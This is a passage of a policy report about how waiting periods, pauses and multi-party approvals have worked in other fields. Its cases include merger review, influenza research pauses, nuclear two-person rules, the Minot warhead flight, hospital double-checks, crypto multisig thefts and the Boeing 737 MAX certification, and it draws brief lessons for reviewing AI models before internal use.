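Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait before closing the deal. Congress passed the law because companies had been merging quietly, leaving the government to sue after their operations were already combined. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, gives the example of El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

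The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* describes the waiting period for mergers, which starts once the companies have filed their forms and normally lasts 30 days. Officials can end it early if they see no problem, or issue a "second request" for documents before it expires if they need to know more. After a second request, the deal cannot close until both companies have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed, so companies that answer slowly wait longer. When the waiting period ends, the companies may close the deal without official approval unless the government takes action. To stop a merger, officials generally have to persuade a court.

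Most deals go ahead without intervention. In the year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 transactions, of which 1,944 were open to a second request. Officials began an initial investigation in 9.7% of those and issued 41 second requests, about 2.1%. The two agencies took action against 18 deals that year, including two that the companies had not reported under the Act. Five of the 18 went to court and five ended in settlements with conditions, while the companies abandoned four and restructured four. In one court case, a judge stopped Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, the only other company with clinical trials under way for a device to treat a potentially fatal heart condition.

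Early termination shortens the wait for the harmless majority of mergers. According to Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026), the agencies resumed early termination in February 2025 and granted it 265 times in the remaining seven months of the fiscal year. From 2016 to 2019, they granted it 1,100 to 1,200 times a year.

Companies that act before the wait ends can be fined for each day of the violation. PolicyRisk gives the statute's base figure as up to $10,000 a day, which inflation adjustments have since raised to more than $50,000. A company can break a waiting period without formally completing a deal, as the case with the record penalty shows. Verdun Oil and its sister company XCL agreed in July 2021 to buy a rival producer, EP Energy, for $1.4 billion. The FTC alleged that they immediately began running parts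 of EP's business and continued for 94 days. It said they stopped EP's planned drilling, helped manage its customer contracts and coordinated prices with it. In January 2025, the three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, or 0.4% of the deal's price. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain much from starting early.

#### Mergers too small to report

The best evidence on what the HSR Act achieves comes from mergers it stopped covering. In 2001 Congress raised the reporting threshold for mergers from $10–15 million to $50 million. The law on which mergers were legal did not change, but the government no longer received advance notice of the smaller ones. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compares these newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report. It also compares mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm customers,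 with other mergers.

Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. Before 2001, the review had therefore deterred companies from proposing many mergers, and the number of deals blocked greatly understates its effect.

That study had to leave out mergers with unpublished prices, which make up about 60% of the total. Lawyers warn clients that announcing a sensitive deal can alert the authorities, so companies have a reason not to publish prices. Wollmann later examined more than 73,000 of these deals in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. Mergers between competitors followed the same trend as other mergers until 2001, then rose relative to them. By 2011, deals with unpublished prices had also risen by nearly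 50% relative to deals with published ones. The exemption therefore seems to have made companies more secretive as well as more willing to merge.

Stapp accepts that the rule change increased mergers but argues that the 2019 study cannot show the extra mergers did harm. The study's industry categories are often far broader than the markets in which companies compete. Authorities also blocked too few mergers, about 13 a year before the change and 9 after, for the data to show whether blocking became rarer.

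Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis answers much of this objection for one industry. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they use clinics close to home. A merger worth a few million dollars can therefore leave them with a single provider. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* summarises the study, which covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report about half of these, and the rest were exempt. The FTC made companies sell clinics in nearly 90% of the reported acquisitions that would have left a local market highly concentrated. It almost never did so for exempt acquisitions, even where one company ended up with a monopoly. After exempt acquisitions that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share admitted to hospital rose by 4 points from 64%.

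Wollmann estimates that reporting every dialysis merger would have brought about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. That cost excludes the companies' paperwork, and the result may not apply to industries where lives are not at stake. But the gap in enforcement between reported and unreported mergers is so wide that it is hard to explain without the notice the government received.

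The merger reporting threshold is now $134 million. Robinson (2026) shows in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* that the system is still heavily used. To learn more from each filing, the government introduced a longer form that took effect in 2025, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down. Greenfield, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *What's Old Is New Again* that the old form returned in March 2026 after an appeals court declined to keep the new one in force during the appeal. Reviews that follow a second request have become shorter, according to Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement*, and the Justice Department announced further streamlining in July 2026.

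### Influenza research

The best-known pause in biology was started by researchers themselves. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the two groups publish their results without the details needed to repeat the work.

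On 20 January 2012, a group of 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They agreed not to make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals or to experiment with the ones that already spread between ferrets, but they would continue to study strains that arose in nature. Nobody policed the agreement, and it applied only to those who had signed it.

The sixty-day pause settled only part of the dispute. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay, and extending the pause. The US board reconsidered revised versions at the end of March. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both were published by the end of June. Governments still had not decided how laboratories should do such work safely or which experiments to fund, so the researchers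 continued the pause.

The voluntary pause on research into making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals ended on 23 January 2013, when 40 researchers declared that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. They asked colleagues not to resume the work where the authorities had yet to set conditions for it, which at the time ruled out research in the United States and US-funded research abroad. A month later the US health department published seven criteria for funding these experiments, including that an experiment address an important public health question that no safer method could answer.

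The second pause came from the US government. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovered that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. In October the White House stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. This pause had no end date. It halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted 10, five on influenza and five on MERS.

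During the pause, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a risk-benefit study of more than a thousand pages, which the biosecurity board used in its recommendations of May 2016. Funding resumed on 19 December 2017 under a new framework. A panel in the health department would review any proposed research expected to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and the department could refuse funding or attach conditions. By early 2019 it had approved work in both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. Critics objected that the department kept the reviewers' names and reasoning secret.

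Nobody has measured whether either pause made a pandemic less likely, because accidents that could cause one are too rare to count. The research could not be dangerous while it was stopped, so it matters more whether it was safer when it resumed. The pauses did lead to a new review, although it let the best-known projects continue. The rules remain unsettled. In May 2025, an executive order again paused federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they missed the deadline.

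### Stock-market halts

A market-wide circuit breaker automatically stops trading when share prices fall by a set amount. During the halt, traders can check the news, raise cash and reconsider their orders. Trading normally restarts after a fixed time without anyone's approval.

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading stopped for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, and a few minutes after the halt its loss reached 7%. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming, which ended the trading day less than half an hour after it began. That evening the regulator suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading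 days.

China's regulator blamed what economists call the magnet effect: as prices near the threshold, investors who fear being locked in sell early, which brings the halt closer. The second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it ended trading for the day, so investors who had just sat through one halt had a strong reason to sell the moment trading resumed. Other factors also pushed prices down that week, including a falling currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the episode cannot show how much of the selling the rule caused.

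Economic theory supports the regulator's explanation. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, presents a model in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and the market more likely to reach the threshold. But in March 2020, the US S&P 500 index fell 7% on four days, triggering a 15-minute halt each time, and never reached the next threshold at 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect on those days. Its members run and use the system, so they had a stake in the finding, but the wide gap between the US thresholds is a plausible reason the US result differed. US regulators made the circuit breaker rule permanent in 2022.

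A trading halt may also help even if it doesn't calm traders. Hautsch and Horvath studied halts in single US stocks in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019). They found no cooling-off effect, since volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both rose after a pause. But pauses interrupted runs of falling or rising prices and helped traders find a price that reflected the available information.

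### Waits that need an examiner

A handgun waiting period would keep most of its value even if nobody did anything during it, because the buyer's impulse would fade anyway. Evidence from single stocks suggests that the benefit of a trading halt comes from what traders learn and decide during the pause, although halts are supposed to work in the same way as the handgun wait.

The 30-day merger wait would achieve almost nothing by itself, because companies that want to buy a competitor would still want to when it ended. Wollmann's comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the wait, since exempt companies avoid both the wait and the duty to give notice, and he attributes the gain in enforcement to the notice. But officials need the wait as well, because before 1976 they often could not undo a completed merger even when they won in court.

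The usefulness of the flu pauses also depended on what people did with the time. Waiting 60 days did not make a virus that spreads between ferrets any less dangerous, and when the 60 days ended without agreed rules, the researchers extended the pause instead of resuming their work.

An AI developer will also still want to use its best model in research after two weeks. Like the merger wait, a wait before internal use therefore needs testers, and someone with the power to act on what they find, to achieve anything beyond the delay itself.

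Merger officials can pause the waiting period until companies answer their questions, although they also work to a deadline and need a court to block a deal. The flu researchers of 2012 had no such powers and relied on an agreement among themselves. Their field was small enough that a few dozen people could speak for most of the laboratories able to do the work, and many of those laboratories depended on public funding.

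## What approval by several parties has achieved in other fields

Requiring two people to approve an action adds a second judgement and can stop anyone from acting alone. Hospitals use such rules mainly to catch mistakes, while nuclear forces and cryptocurrency firms also need them to stop traitors and thieves. For both purposes, a second approval is worth much less if whatever misled or corrupted one approver also affects the other.

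### How shared errors weaken a second check

Suppose each of two checkers misses 5% of faults, and either of them can stop the work. If their misses are independent, the share of faults that both miss is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

One fault in 400 gets through, compared with one in 20 for a single checker.

Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both of them. These shared misses make up 1% of all faults (a fifth of 5%), and the second checker never catches them. Each checker misses another 4% for unrelated reasons, and both do so by coincidence in about 0.04 × 0.04 of cases. The total is

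0.01 + (0.04 × 0.04) = 0.0116, or about 1.2%

That is still better than one checker, but it lets through four to five times as many faults as two independent checkers would. Adding a third checker with the same weakness lowers the share of faults that get through only to about 1.0%. Keeping two checkers and halving the share of misses that have a common cause lowers it to 0.7%. When checkers tend to miss the same faults, making them more independent can therefore help more than adding another.

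Checkers make the same errors when they read the same faulty document, use the same faulty instrument or learned the same wrong method. They also influence each other. In interviews for *Double checking medicines*, a study of medication errors, participants described deference to authority, a reduced sense of responsibility, checking by habit and lack of time. A junior who defers to a senior repeats the senior's mistake, and two people in a hurry tend to skip the same step.

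### Two-person rules and coded locks

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or the equipment that controls one. Two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or forbidden act by the other. Russia's nuclear guard forces require three people, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). In US missile launch centres, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

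The rule does not help if everyone present wants to misuse the weapon, or if a foreign army seizes it. A permissive action link, a coded lock built into the weapon, guards against both. The people holding the weapon cannot arm it until a higher authority elsewhere consents and sends the code. Bellovin (2004) quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing such a lock to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

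Bellovin traces the locks to worries about America's allies. By the early 1960s, the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some with allied forces. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that US troops held (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). Officials hoped the locks would prevent unauthorised use by a single deranged person and, though this was harder, by American or allied units at times of high tension.

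Many commanders disliked the idea because a lock might jam or the code might arrive too late. They thought a weapon that failed in war was a greater danger than one misused in peacetime. The government pressed ahead in Europe, and the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority for resources. The government moved more slowly on long-range missiles based at home. In August 1963, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman missile until officials had considered a feasibility report.

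Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force eventually put locks on the missiles, but that Strategic Air Command kept all the codes set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing could delay a launch. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code. If Blair was right, the party that was supposed to need a second approval could supply it itself.

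### Six warheads at Minot

In 2007 the US Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, after removing their nuclear warheads. Each B-52 bomber carried six missiles under each wing, on a rack called a pylon. On 30 August, one flight carried six missiles with their warheads still inside.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of schedule. Staff at Minot decided to replace one of the pylons they had planned to send with another, because some of the second pylon's parts were closer to expiring. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for their daily work. The crews therefore fetched the original pylon, which nobody had prepared for the flight.

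Four groups should then have noticed the warheads. The crew that opened the storage building had to verify the contents of every missile there, and the towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew each had to verify them again. None did so properly. The navigator checked only one missile, on the pylon that carried no nuclear warheads, according to Major General Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*. Staff at Minot's control centre also failed to look up the pylons in a database, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*.

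The bomber flew more than 1,400 miles to Barksdale, where the crew that came to move the missiles into storage followed the procedure and found the warheads. By then, more than 36 hours had passed without anyone noticing that the warheads were missing, Senator Carl Levin said at the hearing printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

If four independent checkers each missed 5% of faults, all four would miss a given fault about once in 160,000 times. The four groups at Minot were not independent. They worked from the same schedule and probably all believed that the missiles carried no warheads, so checking seemed pointless. Raaberg found that the people who drew up the schedule also "trusted each other, but never verified the information they received".

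The checks had also been weakening for years. The initial verification was supposed to take about 45 minutes, with nothing else happening in the building until it ended, but crews had started connecting the trailer during it to save time. The Air Force had stopped requiring each group to sign for bomber weapons by serial number when it took them over, though it kept that step for the warheads of long-range missiles. Crews had once marked harmless pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but at Minot they now used only a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. No one above the base's own wing had adequately reviewed any of these changes, and inspectors had not noticed them.

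Air Force leaders told the Senate that the cause was a breakdown of leadership and discipline among a small group at the two bases. They removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily withdrew 90 people's certification for nuclear work. The Defense Science Board blamed a much wider decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the Cold War. Its interviews support this explanation, because crews not involved in the incident were confused about the same rules, and some did not think that "verify" meant they had to look. A later Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management also found a serious erosion of focus, expertise and discipline, and cited an earlier case in which the military mistakenly shipped missile parts to Taiwan.

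The controls on arming the missiles worked. Raaberg reports that the codes remained secure and that the bomber's crew could not have armed or launched them. In an emergency, however, the crew could have dropped the missiles without knowing what they were. A control that physically prevents an action works even when the people involved are mistaken, but a check that someone has to remember to make may fail because that person already holds the belief it is supposed to test.

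The three inquiries into the incident made 132 recommendations between them. The Defense Science Board recommended restoring the signed handovers and storing live and harmless missiles separately, which would make confusion less likely. It also called for more thorough inspections. But about three and a half years after the incident, it recommended reducing the number of inspections of bomber and missile units, as Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board*.

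### Whether more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at US nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the danger. He argued that each extra guard raises the chance that one of them is working for the attackers, and an armed insider may defeat the whole force. Guards may also do less when they expect others to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. Sagan also argued that people who feel better protected may take greater risks.

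Sagan had described an earlier case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In the 1960s, a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs circled above the US radar station at Thule in Greenland. If the station went silent, the bomber's crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or only its radio had failed. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The bombs did not cause a nuclear explosion, but the backup had created a new risk that one would silence the station and the bomber at once and look to commanders like the start of a war.

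The Minot incident is consistent with the part of the argument about shirking. Raaberg found that everyone in the munitions squadron, from its commander down, assumed that the others were doing their jobs. The incident doesn't show that four checks were worse than one, since nobody knows how carefully a single crew would have looked if it had been the only safeguard.

In a reply to Sagan, Bunn accepts that guards affect each other's performance but shows how much the conclusion depends on the strength of the effect. In Sagan's example, a lone guard stops an attack 75% of the time, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn changed the loss to 15% of the guards' remaining effectiveness, and then to 5%. The table gives the chance, under each assumption, that at least one guard stops the attack.

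| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With Sagan's numbers, protection is best with two guards and falls to zero with six, but with a loss of 5% it keeps improving as guards are added. Bunn found no public data on which curve is right but considers the collapse to zero implausible, because many sites choose to employ large guard forces. Extra guards can also make each other braver, since people who expect to lose a fight may run away. A very small force may also not have enough people to apply a two-person rule. Bunn suggested settling the question with the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

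In another reply, *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) thought redundancy had little relevance to protecting nuclear sites and preferred to start by assessing the risks. The economic model in *Redundancy and Reliability* supports Sagan by showing that free-riding alone can make a system with more backups less reliable. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Failures with a common cause made the system backfire, and shirking wasted effort and made those failures worse. The extra risks that people take when they feel safe did not cause a backfire.

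By the earlier rough arithmetic, two approvers who share a fifth of their misses do better than one careful approver unless relying on each other raises each one's miss rate from 5% to more than about 16%. Moderate shirking would therefore reduce the benefit of a second check without making it harmful. Experiments are needed to find out whether real checkers slacken that much, and the largest body of evidence comes from hospitals.

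### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse compares the drug with the prescription and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse supplies part of the answer. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a medication safety officer who gives the example of a nurse asking "can you check this morphine?" instead of "what is this?". The second nurse then expects to find morphine and is more likely to see it.

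The most detailed observational study comes from a children's hospital in Sydney. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) summarises the study, which Westbrook's team published in 2021. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave more than 5,100 doses to more than 1,500 children. The hospital required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of these doses. Nurses did an independent check for 1% of the doses that required one. For about 93%, the check was primed, meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result.

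For doses that the hospital required nurses to double-check, the error rate was 72 per 100 doses when they did so and 71 when they did not. These figures include many small departures from procedure that could do little harm, but double-checking made no significant difference to the potential severity of errors either. Nurses nearly always followed the rule, at least in form, so there were few unchecked doses for comparison, and double-checking may still have a modest benefit. Too few of the checks were independent to learn much about the effect of independent checking.

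Nurses sometimes asked for a second check when the rules did not require one. When they did, there were 29 errors per 100 doses, against 37 for comparable drugs that only one nurse checked. A second check may help more when a nurse has a reason to want it. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking. Although the researchers adjusted for this, an observational study can't rule out other similar differences.

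Westbrook cites a study of a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring a second check for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, the researchers found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. However, they counted only the errors that staff reported, so they missed any that nobody noticed.

To test the effect of independent checking, Westbrook's team ran a randomised simulation in which 82 nurses worked alone and in pairs on sets of medicines with planted errors. Nurses working alone found 66% of the errors, and pairs doing independent double-checks found 78%. If two nurses each missed 34% independently, the pair would miss about 12%, but these pairs missed 22%. Either the nurses in a pair tended to miss the same errors or they tried less hard than they did alone.

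There was some evidence that nurses tried less hard when they checked in pairs. Those with under five years' experience found noticeably more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker of a pair. Independent double-checking brought them no significant gain, while experienced nurses improved from 63% to 83%. Westbrook emphasises the loss of effort and calls for an end to compulsory double-checks. Independent checks did better in the trial overall than readers would expect from that argument, although the nurses said they had no time for them on a busy ward.

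Studies of other kinds of work are also mixed. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, and none found that two people detected errors better than one. But *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), a simulation with 198 participants, found that pairs who checked independently were more accurate at spotting misrouted trains than pairs who worked together.

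Researchers disagree about what hospitals should do when there is so little good evidence on double-checking. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies. Three were good, and only one of those linked double-checks to fewer errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, replied that the review mostly revealed a shortage of good research, and defended independent checks for carefully chosen drugs. Staff might also have time to follow a rule limited to those drugs. Double-checks in the Sydney hospital took an estimated 133 nurse-hours a day, not counting time spent finding a second nurse.

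Many hospitals don't explain how the second nurse should check medication. Halligan and colleagues examined policies from 82 English hospital organisations and found that 63% required an independent check, but only 26% described how to do one or why independence mattered. Of 48 medication safety officers who answered a survey, 4% thought that staff always followed the policy. Training alone is unlikely to stop staff from skipping checks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, link skipped checks to interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague, and conclude that hospitals would have to redesign the work.

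These studies measure honest mistakes. Hospitals also require two signatures for drugs such as opioids to prevent theft, and a second nurse who misses dosing errors can still make stealing harder. A finding that double-checks catch few dosing errors therefore doesn't show that they fail against someone acting in bad faith.

### Approval boards in software

At many large companies, a change advisory board of managers and specialists must approve changes to important software before they go live. The board's members usually did not write the software and may never read the code. They see a description of the change, its expected effects and a plan for undoing it.

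The best-known evidence on boards that approve software changes is in *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim that draws on several years of surveys of software professionals. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released changes less often and took longer both to get each change into use and to recover from failures, but the share of their changes that failed was no lower. Teams performed better if they had no formal approval process or relied on peer review, in which another programmer reads the code. The 2019 *State of DevOps* report, from the same research programme, again found no sign that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failures.

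A slow approval board can even increase the risk of each release. If approval takes two weeks, programmers tend to save up their changes and submit them together. A large bundle is harder to understand than a small change, and when something breaks, finding the cause takes longer.

But the survey cannot show that removing a board would be safe. The same people reported both how their company approved changes and how well its software worked, so their general opinion of their employer could have influenced both answers. Causation could also run the other way, because companies often create a board after a bad failure. Banks and hospitals may have both stricter approval and older, more fragile systems than a young internet company. Even if a board prevented some failures in a fragile system, that system might still fail as often as a sturdier one with no board.

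The failure rate is also a poor measure for rare disasters because it counts a change that breaks a button the same as one that wipes out customer accounts. A board might stop one catastrophic change in ten years without visibly affecting the rate. The survey is better evidence against sending every routine change to a distant committee than against requiring outside approval for a few dangerous ones. Peer review works only while the reviewer can understand the code, which is harder when AI writes large amounts of it.

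### Shared signatures for digital money

Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency account can usually send its money anywhere, and nobody can reverse the payment. Firms with large sums therefore split control among several keys and require a minimum number of signatures for each payment. Computers reject any payment with too few signatures, but in two large thefts the payments had enough.

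Ronin was a network that handled money for players of the online game *Axie Infinity*. Withdrawals needed approval from five of nine validators, computers that each held a key. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of them. In late 2021, when traffic was heavy, the organisation behind another validator allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended within weeks, but nobody cancelled the permission. In March 2022, thieves who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems used its four keys and that permission to get the five approvals they needed to withdraw about $600 million. Ronin's operators noticed six days later, after a customer could not withdraw money.

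Some made-up numbers illustrate how much the convenience could raise the risk of theft. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance of breaking into any one organisation, and a transfer needs five of nine signatures. If nine unconnected organisations held one key each, the chance of capturing at least five keys would be about 0.09%. If one organisation could produce five signatures, the chance would be at least 10%, more than a hundred times as high. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the minimum to eight signatures, which made it harder for a single company to supply enough of them.

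In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, which kept part of its reserves in a wallet that needed signatures from several of its staff. The thieves obtained genuine signatures, without controlling the signers' keys, by tampering with the outside software that the staff used to view and approve payments. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but they were approving a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Each signer also had a separate device for signing, but it displayed the transaction in a form that was very hard for a person to interpret.

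At Bybit, more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same screen. One signer with separate software that translated the transaction into plain terms could have seen what it would do and refused to sign. Reviewers of an AI model would have the same weakness if they all judged it from a single summary by its developer.

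## How competition wears checks down

A developer can mislead its reviewers by leaving facts out of what it shows them, and it has a strong reason to do so when a rival is gaining ground. Boeing got every approval it needed for the 737 MAX while the regulator misunderstood one of the aircraft's most dangerous systems. Pressure for speed also weakened the checks on new medicines and on the space shuttle. In all three cases the checks stayed in force, and most of the people involved believed they were following them.

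### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before US airlines can carry passengers in a new model of airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees decide on its behalf whether parts comply. At Boeing, these employees, known as authorised representatives, were supposed to judge a design as an FAA engineer would, but Boeing chose, managed and paid them.

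In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing gave up on designing a new aircraft and put new engines on the 737, a design first certified in 1967. The engines were larger and sat further forward, so the aircraft handled differently in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

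Boeing also promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could fly the MAX without simulator training. Under a December 2011 contract, Boeing would have to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

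The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, traces warnings about MCAS inside Boeing. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. In 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS, but Boeing kept the design.

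On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing never redid its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed to account for the added power.

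The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

At least four authorised representatives had known about the ten-second test. The committee found no evidence that they or anyone else at Boeing told the FAA, and Boeing said the rules did not require it to. The Transportation Department's inspector general similarly found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

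Delegation put knowledgeable people close to the design, and some of them noticed the fault years before it killed anyone, but their concerns never reached the FAA, which could have refused approval. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised representatives, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787.

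It is harder to say how much competition contributed to this. The 2013 minutes and the Southwest contract are good evidence that cost and training affected how Boeing described MCAS. They are weaker evidence about the decision to rely on one sensor, which engineers might have made by mistake even without a competitor. The chief project engineer told the committee that he had approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used only one sensor.

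In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the agency a say in who can act on its behalf, and forbids companies to interfere with those people. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating findings on critical new features. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* notes that the Act allows larger fines for undue pressure. It also describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases in which the FAA alleged such pressure, an amount close to what Boeing would have owed Southwest on a single aircraft.

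Congress soon relaxed part of the new law. Most modern airliners have a central system that shows pilots which of several alarms to deal with first. The FAA had excused the MAX from having one after Boeing argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. The 2020 Act required the system on any airliner certified after December 2022. The FAA had still not certified two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by then, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Boeing had argued that having two different alarm systems within one family of aircraft could confuse pilots. The FAA cleared the MAX 10 in October 2026, after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

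The FAA has also handed back some of the work it took over after the crashes. In 2019 it took over the job of confirming that each finished MAX was fit to fly, which is separate from certifying the design, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From September 2025, FAA and Boeing inspectors did this work in alternate weeks, and the FAA found that the two groups reached similar results. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the agency therefore returned the job to Boeing in July 2026, so that FAA inspectors could look for defects earlier in production.

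Alternating weeks gave the FAA evidence about Boeing's inspections that it had lacked. But Boeing's staff knew the agency was comparing them, so the trial cannot show how carefully they will work when the agency is not comparing them.

### Drug reviews with a deadline

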